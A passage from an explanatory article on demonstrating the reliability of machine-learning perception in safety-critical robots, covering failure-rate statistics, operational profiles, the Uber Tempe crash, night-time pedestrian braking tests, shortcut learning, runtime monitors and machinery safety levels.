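One failure in 2,995 encounters raises the upper limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. Showing 1 in 1,000 while allowing one failure takes about 4,740 encounters, and allowing two takes about 6,300.

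The team has to choose the number of permitted failures before the test. Suppose it plans for none, sees one, and then extends the test to 4,740 encounters, hoping to see no more. A vehicle with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Extending the test again after more failures would raise that figure further.

### Frames, encounters and people

The n in the formula has to count encounters rather than frames, because misses tend to persist from frame to frame and so the frames are not independent trials. The earlier recording contained 1,000 encounters in 18,000 frames. If the detector misses nobody, the upper limit on its miss rate is therefore about 1 in 330. Counting frames would wrongly give 1 in 6,000.

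Encounters can also be related. Suppose the 1,000 encounters involve 20 workers who each walk in front of the vehicle 50 times. If detection depends mainly on who the person is, the test has in effect only 20 independent trials. The upper limit on the share of people the detector consistently misses is then 14%, so the team could not rule out that it misses one person in ten.

This matters little if those 20 workers are the entire staff and always wear the same clothes, but a great deal if the maker wants to sell the vehicle to other warehouses. The team has to sample warehouses as well to support a claim about all of them, and a test at three sites includes only three trials of whatever differs between sites.

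### Matching the tests to real use

The formula is also valid only if the test encounters follow the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in real use. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 10,000 people who are standing and 1 in 100 who are kneeling. In a warehouse where 1% of the people it encounters are kneeling, it misses about 1 person in 5,000. In a second warehouse, where workers kneel to pack the lower shelves, 20% are kneeling and it misses about 1 in 480. The detector would pass a test of 2,995 encounters at the first warehouse more than half the time, although it fails the 1 in 1,000 requirement at the second.

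Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make this point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. A team can partly convert a detector's result to a new site if it has measured the miss rate for each kind of encounter and knows how often each kind occurs there.

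*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes debug testing, which aims to find failures, from assessment testing, which aims to estimate how often they occur. Deliberately hard test sets suit debug testing. A tester looking for failures will choose cases such as crouching people, dim corners and reflective jackets, so the share of these tests that fail is a poor estimate of how often the model will fail in ordinary operation.

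Reweighting can turn such a test into an estimate. Suppose a set has 500 encounters with people partly hidden behind pallets and 500 ordinary ones. The detector misses 25 of the hidden people and one of the others, so its raw miss rate is 2.6%. If only 2% of real encounters involve hidden people, the estimate for real use is

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.3%.

This estimate is still uncertain, mainly because ordinary encounters make up 98% of use and one miss in 500 of them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.95%. The team used half its trials on rare cases, which was sensible for finding faults but left too few ordinary trials to set a tight upper limit on the miss rate. Weighting the results also does not make the estimate representative if the testers chose the hardest cases of hidden people they could think of, because those cases do not represent the hidden people the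 vehicle will meet.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme by Guerriero and colleagues that selects test inputs to expose as many misclassifications as possible while keeping the estimate of the overall misclassification rate unbiased.

### Retrained models and unrecorded failures

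A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. After a failure, engineers usually want to retrain the detector, and the count of failure-free encounters then restarts from zero. A maker that updates a fleet of 100 continuously running robots every month collects about 73,000 hours on each version. If no failure occurs in that time, the data support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 4 per 100,000 hours, which is some 40 times too high for a target of one per million hours.

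Software engineers have tried to avoid this restart with reliability growth models, which use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable a program is after the latest repair. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the model estimated a mean time to the next failure of 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. The estimate grew less than fourfold while the running time grew almost twelvefold, because testing tends to expose frequent faults first and leave the rare ones.

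Most of these models also assume that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much harm it might do. The assumption is even less suitable for a neural network, because retraining can change any of its weights.

The result also depends on reviewers recognising each failure. If they notice only 80% of the vehicle's failures, a test of 2,995 encounters with no recorded failure supports a failure-rate limit of 1 in 800, not 1 in 1,000. The correction is easy when this percentage is known, but it rarely is. In dark video, reviewers are likely to overlook the same people the detector misses, so the share of failures they notice may be lowest where it matters most.

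The definition of failure must also fit the hazard. Two of SMIRK's simulated runs ended in collisions but counted as passes because the car had begun to brake. A test that uses this definition can bound how often the car fails to start braking, but it can't bound how often the car collides.

### Why tests alone cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 set out the problem for life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. This corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

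Removing faults during the test does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to published data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. According to the model, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They also considered redundancy, such as having three teams write separate versions of a program and using the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the versions fail independently, the majority is wrong on about 3 inputs in 10¹², or about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at one input per second. Without independence, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² failures per hour.

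Testing cannot settle whether versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour when the true rate is 10⁻⁵. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently.

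Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who begins with no opinion, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance that the system will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. To claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000, an observer must rely almost entirely on what they believed about the system before the test.

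A good track record cannot justify such a strong belief. If a company's first n products all met their reliability target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next will do so is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. This calculation assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

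Both papers deal mainly with targets that few robots have to meet. Butler and Finelli classify one failure per million hours as "moderate" reliability, and a team can show that with a fleet in a few years if nobody changes the model. In their 2011 look back at *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How much reliability a team can show depends on the system and on how much failure-free operation the team can observe.

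Their argument still applies to a new robot, because somebody has to decide whether to sell it before the fleet that could provide the evidence exists. There are three main ways to reduce what the tests have to show.

### Giving each layer a modest target

A robot can have several layers of protection, each with a reliability target that testing can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that never allows an assessor to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. About 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to demonstrate that probability. Achieving a lower one requires separate equipment.

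Suppose tests have shown that the warehouse vehicle's camera system fails in at most 1 encounter in 1,000. At 20 encounters an hour, it could fail as often as once every 50 hours. If a laser scanner can also trigger the brakes, keeping the rate at which both systems fail to one per million hours requires the scanner to fail in at most 1 in 20,000 of the encounters in which the camera system fails.

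The last condition matters because of Butler and Finelli's point about independence. The scanner may work in 99.999% of encounters and still miss many of the people the camera misses. For example, someone lying on the floor may look unfamiliar to the camera's detector and also be below the scanner's beam. The team should therefore collect cases the camera missed and test the scanner on those.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layers of this kind for self-driving cars. The last layer is a simple emergency brake with a basic sensor such as radar, which engineers can assure by traditional methods within narrow conditions. A middle layer, which may use machine learning, has the easier task of reducing how often the emergency brake needs to act. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the benefit of different layers is hard to estimate in any particular case.

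### Starting from earlier evidence

A team usually has some evidence before a test begins, such as results from an earlier version, laboratory tests or proofs for parts of the input range. Bayesian statistics can use this evidence, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns probabilities across all possible failure rates. Nobody can justify a prior in such detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states one partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the vehicle fails in no more than 1 encounter in 10,000". The calculation then uses the least favourable prior distribution that agrees with this statement. For a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the least favourable case puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000. After n encounters without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim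 are

(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.9999 ÷ 0.999)ⁿ.

To reach 95% confidence, the odds have to be 19 to 1. The number of encounters depends heavily on the initial belief:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 or better | Failure-free encounters for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs little more than a quarter of the 2,995 encounters in the standard test, while one who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more than that number. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor does not specify, but it takes the stated confidence as given. If the 90% is only a hopeful guess, the shorter test is unjustified, so the safety case has to show where the figure comes from.

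Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that, for conventional software, evidence of good development practice bears on the probability that a program has no faults. A small program might plausibly be fault-free. It is hard to argue this for a camera detector, which will almost certainly miss someone eventually, so the prior belief has to be about whether its failure rate is low.

### Testing faster than real time

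A robot may spend most of its working hours without meeting the situation being tested. If people enter a largely automated warehouse once a day, 2,995 encounters would take more than eight years to occur naturally, but staff can stage them in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli recognise that time can be saved this way when a system receives inputs rarely and each test runs quickly. They calculate that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets even their strictest target if it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. They exclude flight controls because these receive ten or more inputs per second, which leaves no idle time to skip.

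Simulation can cover more encounters. If each simulated encounter takes half a second of computing, 100 computers can run 60 million of them in three and a half days. For a robot that has 20 encounters an hour, that is enough in principle to show a failure rate of one per million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but that the main doubt was then whether the simulator and the software that judges the results could be trusted. A simulator with eight human figures can produce 60 million encounters, but they all use the same eight figures. It can also produce only the situations its makers have programmed. If one real encounter in a million involves something the makers left out, such as a person wrapped in packing film, the simulated failure rate does not include failures in those encounters. The simulation may still be useful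 for testing the tracker and the brakes, whose behaviour depends more on distances and speeds than on appearance.

### Adding up failures cell by cell

Zhao and colleagues combine an operational profile with robustness tests to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in use. Dong and colleagues later extended the model to robots. It uses the same weighted sum as the reweighting example, but with very small regions of the input space, called cells, in place of categories such as "partly hidden":

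failure probability = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ,

where wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and eᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong.

Their simplest example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square, described by two numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier assigns it one of two labels, which might represent red and green traffic lights.

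The assessor first divides the square into cells small enough that all points in a cell have the same correct label. The closest two points with different labels were about 0.004 apart, so Zhao and colleagues used cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

They then use kernel density estimation to estimate how often each cell occurs. This method places a small, smooth hill of probability over every collected point and adds the hills together. The height of the sum at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives w.

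To find e, a program picks random points inside the cell and counts the classifier's wrong answers. If the cell contains a labelled point, that point's label counts as the correct answer; otherwise, the classifier's own most common answer does. Cells that contain points with different labels count as complete failures.

Finally, the program multiplies w by e for each cell and adds up the results. If a verifier proves that the classifier is right throughout 70% of a cell, the assessor can also use that result, cautiously treating the other 30% as errors.

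Zhao and colleagues also tried a modified version on two standard image collections:

| Data | Error on test data | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (very small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.44% |

The estimates for images are higher because the model also tests artificial variations around each image, and these classifiers perform poorly on them. Testing these variations makes the estimates more realistic only if a camera would produce them. Zhao and colleagues assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, an assumption they say a safety case would have to justify.

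The result for the square is harder to accept. If the test points follow the operational profile, the error on them directly estimates the error in use, yet the model's figure is almost four times lower. The rule for empty cells may be part of the reason. If the classifier is wrong everywhere in an empty cell, the rule counts it as right everywhere, because the rule relies on the classifier's own vote. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule fails in regions where the classifier does very badly, which are the regions a safety assessor most needs to find.

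The stated uncertainty also needs checking. Both papers give a 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899% for the square, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula produces that limit only if the column labelled as the variance contains the standard deviation. If it does contain the variance, the upper limit should be about 0.88%.

### The underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues applied the model to a small underwater robot that inspects equipment and then docks by itself. They simulated the robot in their laboratory's wave tank with six objects in the water, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage in which the robot docks. A YOLOv3 network recognises the objects. If the network mistakes one object for another, the robot may come too close and damage the object.

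Each image has 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 196,608 values in total. Splitting the range of each value in half would produce 2^196,608 cells, a number with about 59,000 digits. No program could test them all, and almost none would contain a collected image from which to estimate how often the cell occurs.

A second network therefore compresses each image into eight numbers. Dong and colleagues estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, where the collected images are less thinly spread. They turn points from it back into images and test the classifier on the neighbourhood of each image, meaning small variations that change each pixel value by up to 0.06. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is about 15 of 256 brightness levels. Since testing every neighbourhood would take too long, they pick some at random and average the results, giving more weight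 to neighbourhoods that occur more often in use.

They plot the estimated failure probability, with its upper limit, against the number of neighbourhoods tested. Training the network to resist harmful changes reduced the estimate, but they had no established target to compare it with. They suggest using the performance of human divers or remote operators as the target, and note that historical data on it may be lacking.

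The compression makes the calculation possible, but the eight numbers blur the background while preserving the main features of the objects. The estimated profile may therefore not distinguish clear water from murky water behind the same pipe. The sample also includes only neighbourhoods of images the team has already collected, so a situation unlike any of them has no weight in the average, however badly the network would handle it.

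An earlier shortcut by Zhao and colleagues has a similar weakness. They tested only the most common cells. For MNIST they tested 170,000, which takes about 20 hours at 0.43 seconds each. They suggest stopping once the tested cells account for, say, 99% of use, and cautiously counting the remaining 1% as failures. The estimated failure rate then can't fall below 1%, which is ten times too high to show a rate of 1 in 1,000.

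Dong and colleagues also ran a trial with a physical wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. The training that had helped underwater reduced the detector's mean average precision on this robot from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

In both robot studies, the estimate covers only whether the network labels an object correctly. Dong and colleagues leave tracking, the object's position and the timing of the detection to future work, and they removed underwater images that had more than one label. The warehouse vehicle's most dangerous error is to produce no box for a person, so its makers would have to redefine e as the share of encounters in which the detector misses someone for too long.

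## What goes wrong in conditions that nobody listed, or that change after deployment?

A failure rate measured in tests applies only to the kinds of encounter in those tests. A deployed robot also faces other kinds, which engineers can overlook in four ways. They may leave a hazard out of the requirements, or a feature such as clothing out of the description of the environment. The model may rely on a shortcut that works equally well on the test images, so no test exposes it. Finally, the site, the camera or the model may change after the tests end.

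### A hazard missing from the requirements

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, shows that the sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, it needed about 41 metres to stop. The detection therefore came early enough, but the software did not predict that she would walk into the car's path:

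| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The woman was crossing where there was no marked crossing, and the system was not designed to account for pedestrians who do that. The software predicted movement partly from a typical goal for each kind of object, such as following a lane, but it had no such goal for a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian, but it never labelled her as one. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions.

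When Uber's software finally predicted a collision, it held back braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The software was also designed not to brake at full force if braking could no longer prevent the crash.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The missing hazard explains why the car needed its operator to intervene, but it does not explain the death by itself, because an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

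People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from marked crossings. The test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians, and their training covered the situation. But Uber had not turned that knowledge into a software requirement. Even 50,000 trips without such a collision would not have exposed the gap. They would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate for the car and operator together was below about one in 17,000 trips.

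*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* finds the same pattern in aviation. The paper attributes all failures of modern aircraft to flaws in requirements validation, which checks whether the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and none to flaws in verification, which checks whether the finished system meets those requirements. Aviation's success with verification offers robot makers little reassurance, because a trained detector is much harder to verify than aircraft software.

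### A feature missing from the environment description

Reflective clothing helps drivers see people at night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested whether it also helps automatic emergency brakes. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing. All three used forward-facing cameras, and two also had radar.

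With dipped headlights, the dummy crossed from the near or far side in one of four outfits, under one of three levels of road lighting, which made 24 conditions. Two more conditions used full beam, with the dummy in black. Each condition had up to three runs. The figures below, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), show the average reduction in speed with dipped headlights. An average below 100% means that at least one run ended in a collision.

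| Car | Road lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on black | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
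| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of its 59 and the Subaru in one of its 53. The researchers chose the mix of conditions, so these rates don't estimate how often the cars would hit someone on the road.

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, which trace the limbs and joints so that drivers recognise a walking person. Compared with black clothing, the jacket helped the Mazda on an unlit road but weakened its braking at 20 lux. A team that tested the jacket only on the unlit road would have concluded that it improves detection.

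In IIHS's standard test, the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating for night-time performance. Testing every pair of listed conditions would not have revealed the problem, because clothing was not on the list. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage makers to design their systems too narrowly, and recommend testing with more kinds of clothing.

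The cause remains unknown. The systems may have registered the strips as separate objects instead of one person. Real safety clothing usually has strips on bright orange or yellow fabric, which might be easier to detect. Because the study tested finished cars, its results cannot separate the network's errors from those of the radar or braking logic, or show what the makers had specified. The warehouse team can easily add the staff's actual workwear to its list of features and test it at every lighting level.

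### Shortcuts that the test images share

A network learns whatever helps it give the right answer on the training data. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on superficial cues that predict the label in training but fail when the data change. Its example is a model trained on pictures of cows in pastures, which may fail to recognize cows on beaches. Testing does not reveal this weakness if the test pictures also show cows in pastures.

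A medical case shows how such a cue gets into the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) recount a study of a network that diagnosed skin cancer and relied strongly on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the collected pictures, but a network meant to help with diagnosis will be used on skin nobody has marked yet.

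Object detectors also depend on an object's surroundings. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) took photographs that each contained one labelled object, such as a vehicle, an animal or a piece of furniture, and replaced only the background with another natural scene. Across five detectors, misses per image rose by 90–227%, while false alarms fell by 33–61%.

The rise in misses would be easy to overlook in an average score. One detector, YOLO26M, kept 93% of its average precision by the study's measure, but its misses rose by 159%. Lowering the score threshold might not help much, because the analysis suggests that the detectors mostly failed to form a candidate box. Pasting an object into a new scene can leave traces that confuse a detector, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also examined unaltered photographs, and they report the same pattern there. Training on images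 with changed contexts recovered part of the lost performance.

A model can learn a shortcut even when the data do not force it to. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, they found that copies of a model with equal test scores could behave differently in stress tests, even if only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting values for training, had changed. If a shortcut were the only way to get the best score, every copy trained the same way would have learned it.

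Suppose 99% of the people in a warehouse test set wear yellow vests. Detector A recognises body shape and finds 97% of people, whatever they wear. Detector B relies on the vest, and finds 98% of people with one and 20% without. Their recall on the whole set is:

A: 97%

B: 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 20% = 97.2%

The team would choose B, which misses four out of five visitors in ordinary clothes. If everyone in the images wore a vest, no score from those images could distinguish the two.

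A paired test can reveal whether the model relies on the vests. The team photographs the same people in the same places with and without vests and compares the results for each pair. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses this design with sounds. Classifiers were trained on recordings with a planted background sound, such as wind behind birdsong, then tested with and without it. Four of the five pairings showed signs of a shortcut. The exception was a dog paired with a clock, so a cue in the training data does not always become a shortcut.

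The team can also train several copies of its detector with different random seeds. If recall for people without vests ranges from 60% to 95% across the copies, the data and requirements don't determine how well the detector finds them. Adding people without vests to the training images and setting a separate requirement for detecting them helps more than picking the best copy. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) cautions that a model can score well under changed conditions by accident, and could then still fail unexpectedly. Paired tests also require somebody to suspect beforehand that the detector relies on a particular cue.

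### Changes after release

Some changes reduce safety even when the model stays the same. About five months before the Tempe crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, who then had to both watch the road and record events. The software relied on an operator to step in during emergencies, so this weakened one of the car's main protections. The NTSB does not list the change in its statement of probable cause, but Uber put two people in each car again when it resumed tests on public roads in the December after the crash.

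Supervision can also weaken without anyone deciding to reduce it. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when an automated system rarely fails. A supervisor who was alert during a robot's first month may therefore be less likely to notice a failure in its second year, especially if the robot has improved.

After each change, the team has to identify which results depended on what has changed. For the warehouse vehicle, the list might look like this:

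| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The lens gets scratched or the sensor ages | Braking distance, decision logic | Misses and false alarms through a lens in that condition |
| Someone replaces or remounts the camera | Braking distance, decision logic | Detection on images from the new position, and errors in estimated distance |
| New racks change the aisles | Processing time, braking on the same floor | Where people first come into view, staged encounters at new corners, detection against the new background |
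| Staff get new workwear | Braking distance, processing time | Misses for each garment by distance, posture and lighting |
| The developers retrain the detector | Hazard analysis, checked labels, braking distance | Every result that came from the old weights, including robustness, proofs and failure rates |

A new layout can make the requirement stricter even if the detector stays the same. The robot in the earlier example travels at 2 metres per second, needs 2.4 metres to stop and had 18 frames to find a person standing 6 metres away. If a new rack hides people until they are 3.5 metres away, the robot has only 1.1 metres left before it must brake. It covers that distance in 0.55 seconds, which gives the detector five frames.

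Camera ageing is harder to notice because it is gradual. The vehicle could photograph the same printed board at its charging station every day, so that the team can track any steady loss of contrast or sharpness and see when the camera is approaching the limit of the tested range. These photographs would not show new clothing or a new habit among staff, so somebody at the site also has to report those.

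Retraining requires repeating a wider range of tests than any other change, because even the same code and data can produce a model that relies on different shortcuts. A better average is not enough to approve the new version. Suppose the old detector misses 20 people in 10,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 15. If the old detector found 12 of those 15, the update has fixed 17 failures but introduced 12 new ones. The team should compare the two versions encounter by encounter and look for what the 12 new failures have in common.

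Repeat tests should also include known failures. Uber recreated the Tempe crash in simulation with software from September 2018. According to the results, the new version would have labelled the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is useful evidence that the repair worked, but it comes from the developer's own simulation of a single encounter, after changes that addressed that kind of encounter.

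### Modelling why conditions occur

A list of features does not explain why people turn up where they do, so it is little help in predicting the effects of a change. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for the underlying causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous systems. They aim for integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems, and conclude that combining several extensions to existing methods in one framework "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

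One possible extension is a model of causes in the environment. In an article on world models (AI systems' internal representations of their surroundings), the University of York asks whether one can represent the causal relationships and operational limits that safety claims depend on. Engineers can ask the same question about a model they draw themselves.

The site of the Tempe crash shows what a causal model might include. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs prohibited crossing there, and the nearest marked crossing was about 115 metres away. A feature list might have recorded only that there was no crossing nearby. A causal model would treat the apparent path and the distant crossing as causes of people walking into the road, which would have been a reason to list that hazard. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash, and the model would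 also predict fewer pedestrians there as a result.

In the warehouse, the model might link the height of the packing shelves to how often staff kneel, and kneeling to missed detections. The team would then know to retest detection of kneeling staff and recalculate the vehicle's failure rate before the manager moves packing to the lower shelves. The links still come from people's knowledge of the site, so the model, like a list, will omit any cause that nobody knows about.

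### Warnings while the robot is working

A runtime monitor is a separate check during operation that looks for unfamiliar inputs or doubtful outputs and triggers a safe response, such as slowing down. One common method uses the features that the detector calculates from each image. The developers record the average μ and standard deviation σ of each feature over the training images. For a new image with feature values z₁ to zₖ, the monitor calculates

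score = ((z₁ − μ₁) ÷ σ₁)² + … + ((zₖ − μₖ) ÷ σₖ)².

With ten features, an ordinary image scores about 10. If four of the features lie three standard deviations from their averages and the other six are ordinary, the score is about 4 × 9 + 6 = 42. More elaborate versions also account for features that vary together. Other monitors reconstruct the image, as SMIRK's does, or run several detectors and measure how much they disagree.

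The developers then choose the score above which the vehicle reacts. These invented results cover 10,000 encounters, or 500 hours of work at 20 encounters an hour. Fifty of the encounters are unfamiliar.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar encounters flagged | Missed warnings | Needless stops | Time between needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 of 50 | 2 | 995 | 30 minutes |
| Medium | 40 of 50 | 10 | 199 | 2.5 hours |
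| High | 30 of 50 | 20 | 50 | 10 hours |

Even at the high threshold, most stops are needless, because ordinary encounters are much more common than ones that require a stop. A lower threshold is easier to tolerate if the robot slows down instead of stopping.

For safety, the share of the detector's misses that the monitor catches matters more than the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags. If the detector misses a person in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 20,000, the monitor has to catch 95% of those misses. Flagging an unfamiliar image that the detector handles correctly does not count toward that 95%. The warning must also come early enough for the vehicle to stop.

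Measured rates depend heavily on the test. SMIRK's check, for example, did much worse on the construction worker than on the other figures. To measure how well a monitor recognises new conditions, a team can leave a known one, such as reflective jackets, out of the training data for both the detector and the monitor, then count how often the monitor flags it. The result is valid for jackets but gives no rate for conditions that nobody has thought of, which are the main reason for having a monitor.

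A monitor that checks only the detector's boxes cannot flag a person the detector missed. A monitor that checks the whole frame can, but a person 100 pixels wide and 200 high fills only about 1% of a high-definition frame, so an image of an unfamiliar person in a familiar aisle can still pass the check.

Monitors that use the detector's own features can also miss what it misses. If detector B has learned to look for vests, a visitor without one may produce almost the same feature values as an empty aisle, so the score is low and the vehicle drives on. Detectors can also make the opposite error. According to *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), they can give high scores to absent objects in scenes where those objects usually appear. In both cases the output is confident and the scene looks familiar, so neither a confidence check nor a familiarity score is likely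 to raise a warning.

A guard that does not depend on recognising the scene covers some of these cases. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* recommends defining a region of safe operation and enforcing it with a relatively simple external system. For a nuclear reactor, its example, a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to do this without a detailed model of the core. The warehouse vehicle's laser scanner could trigger the brakes whenever the free distance ahead falls below the stopping distance, whatever the obstacle is.

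Uber's car had a second system of this general kind, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber had switched it off during automated driving to avoid possible interference between the radars. In a later track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system switched on.

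Such a brake needs its own evidence because a guard that relies on a camera may miss the same people as the main detector. In the clothing tests, emergency brakes from two other makers did not respond to a dummy in reflective strips.

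## Do standards, regulators and certifiers accept this evidence for a safety function?

An independent emergency brake can protect people the main detector misses, but its maker still has to show that it is reliable enough. Established machinery standards cover this kind of claim, and in 2026 companies announced a sensor and a robot arm certified under them. The matching requirements for trained networks were still in draft.

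### What PL d and SIL 2 measure

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves to remove or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. This definition covers the warehouse vehicle's stopping for people but not its finding the right shelf.

Standards grade safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously, meaning that the protection is missing when someone needs it. ISO 13849 uses Performance Levels (PL), and IEC 61508 uses Safety Integrity Levels (SIL):

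| Performance Level | Comparable SIL | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

PL d and SIL 2 allow between one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours. The required level depends on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are near it and whether they could get out of the way.

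Engineers calculate the rate from failure data on the parts. Suppose a sensor's electronics fail dangerously once in 100 years of continuous use, or 876,000 hours, and built-in checks catch 90% of those failures and stop the vehicle. The remaining rate is

(1 ÷ 876,000) × (1 − 0.9) = 1.14 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

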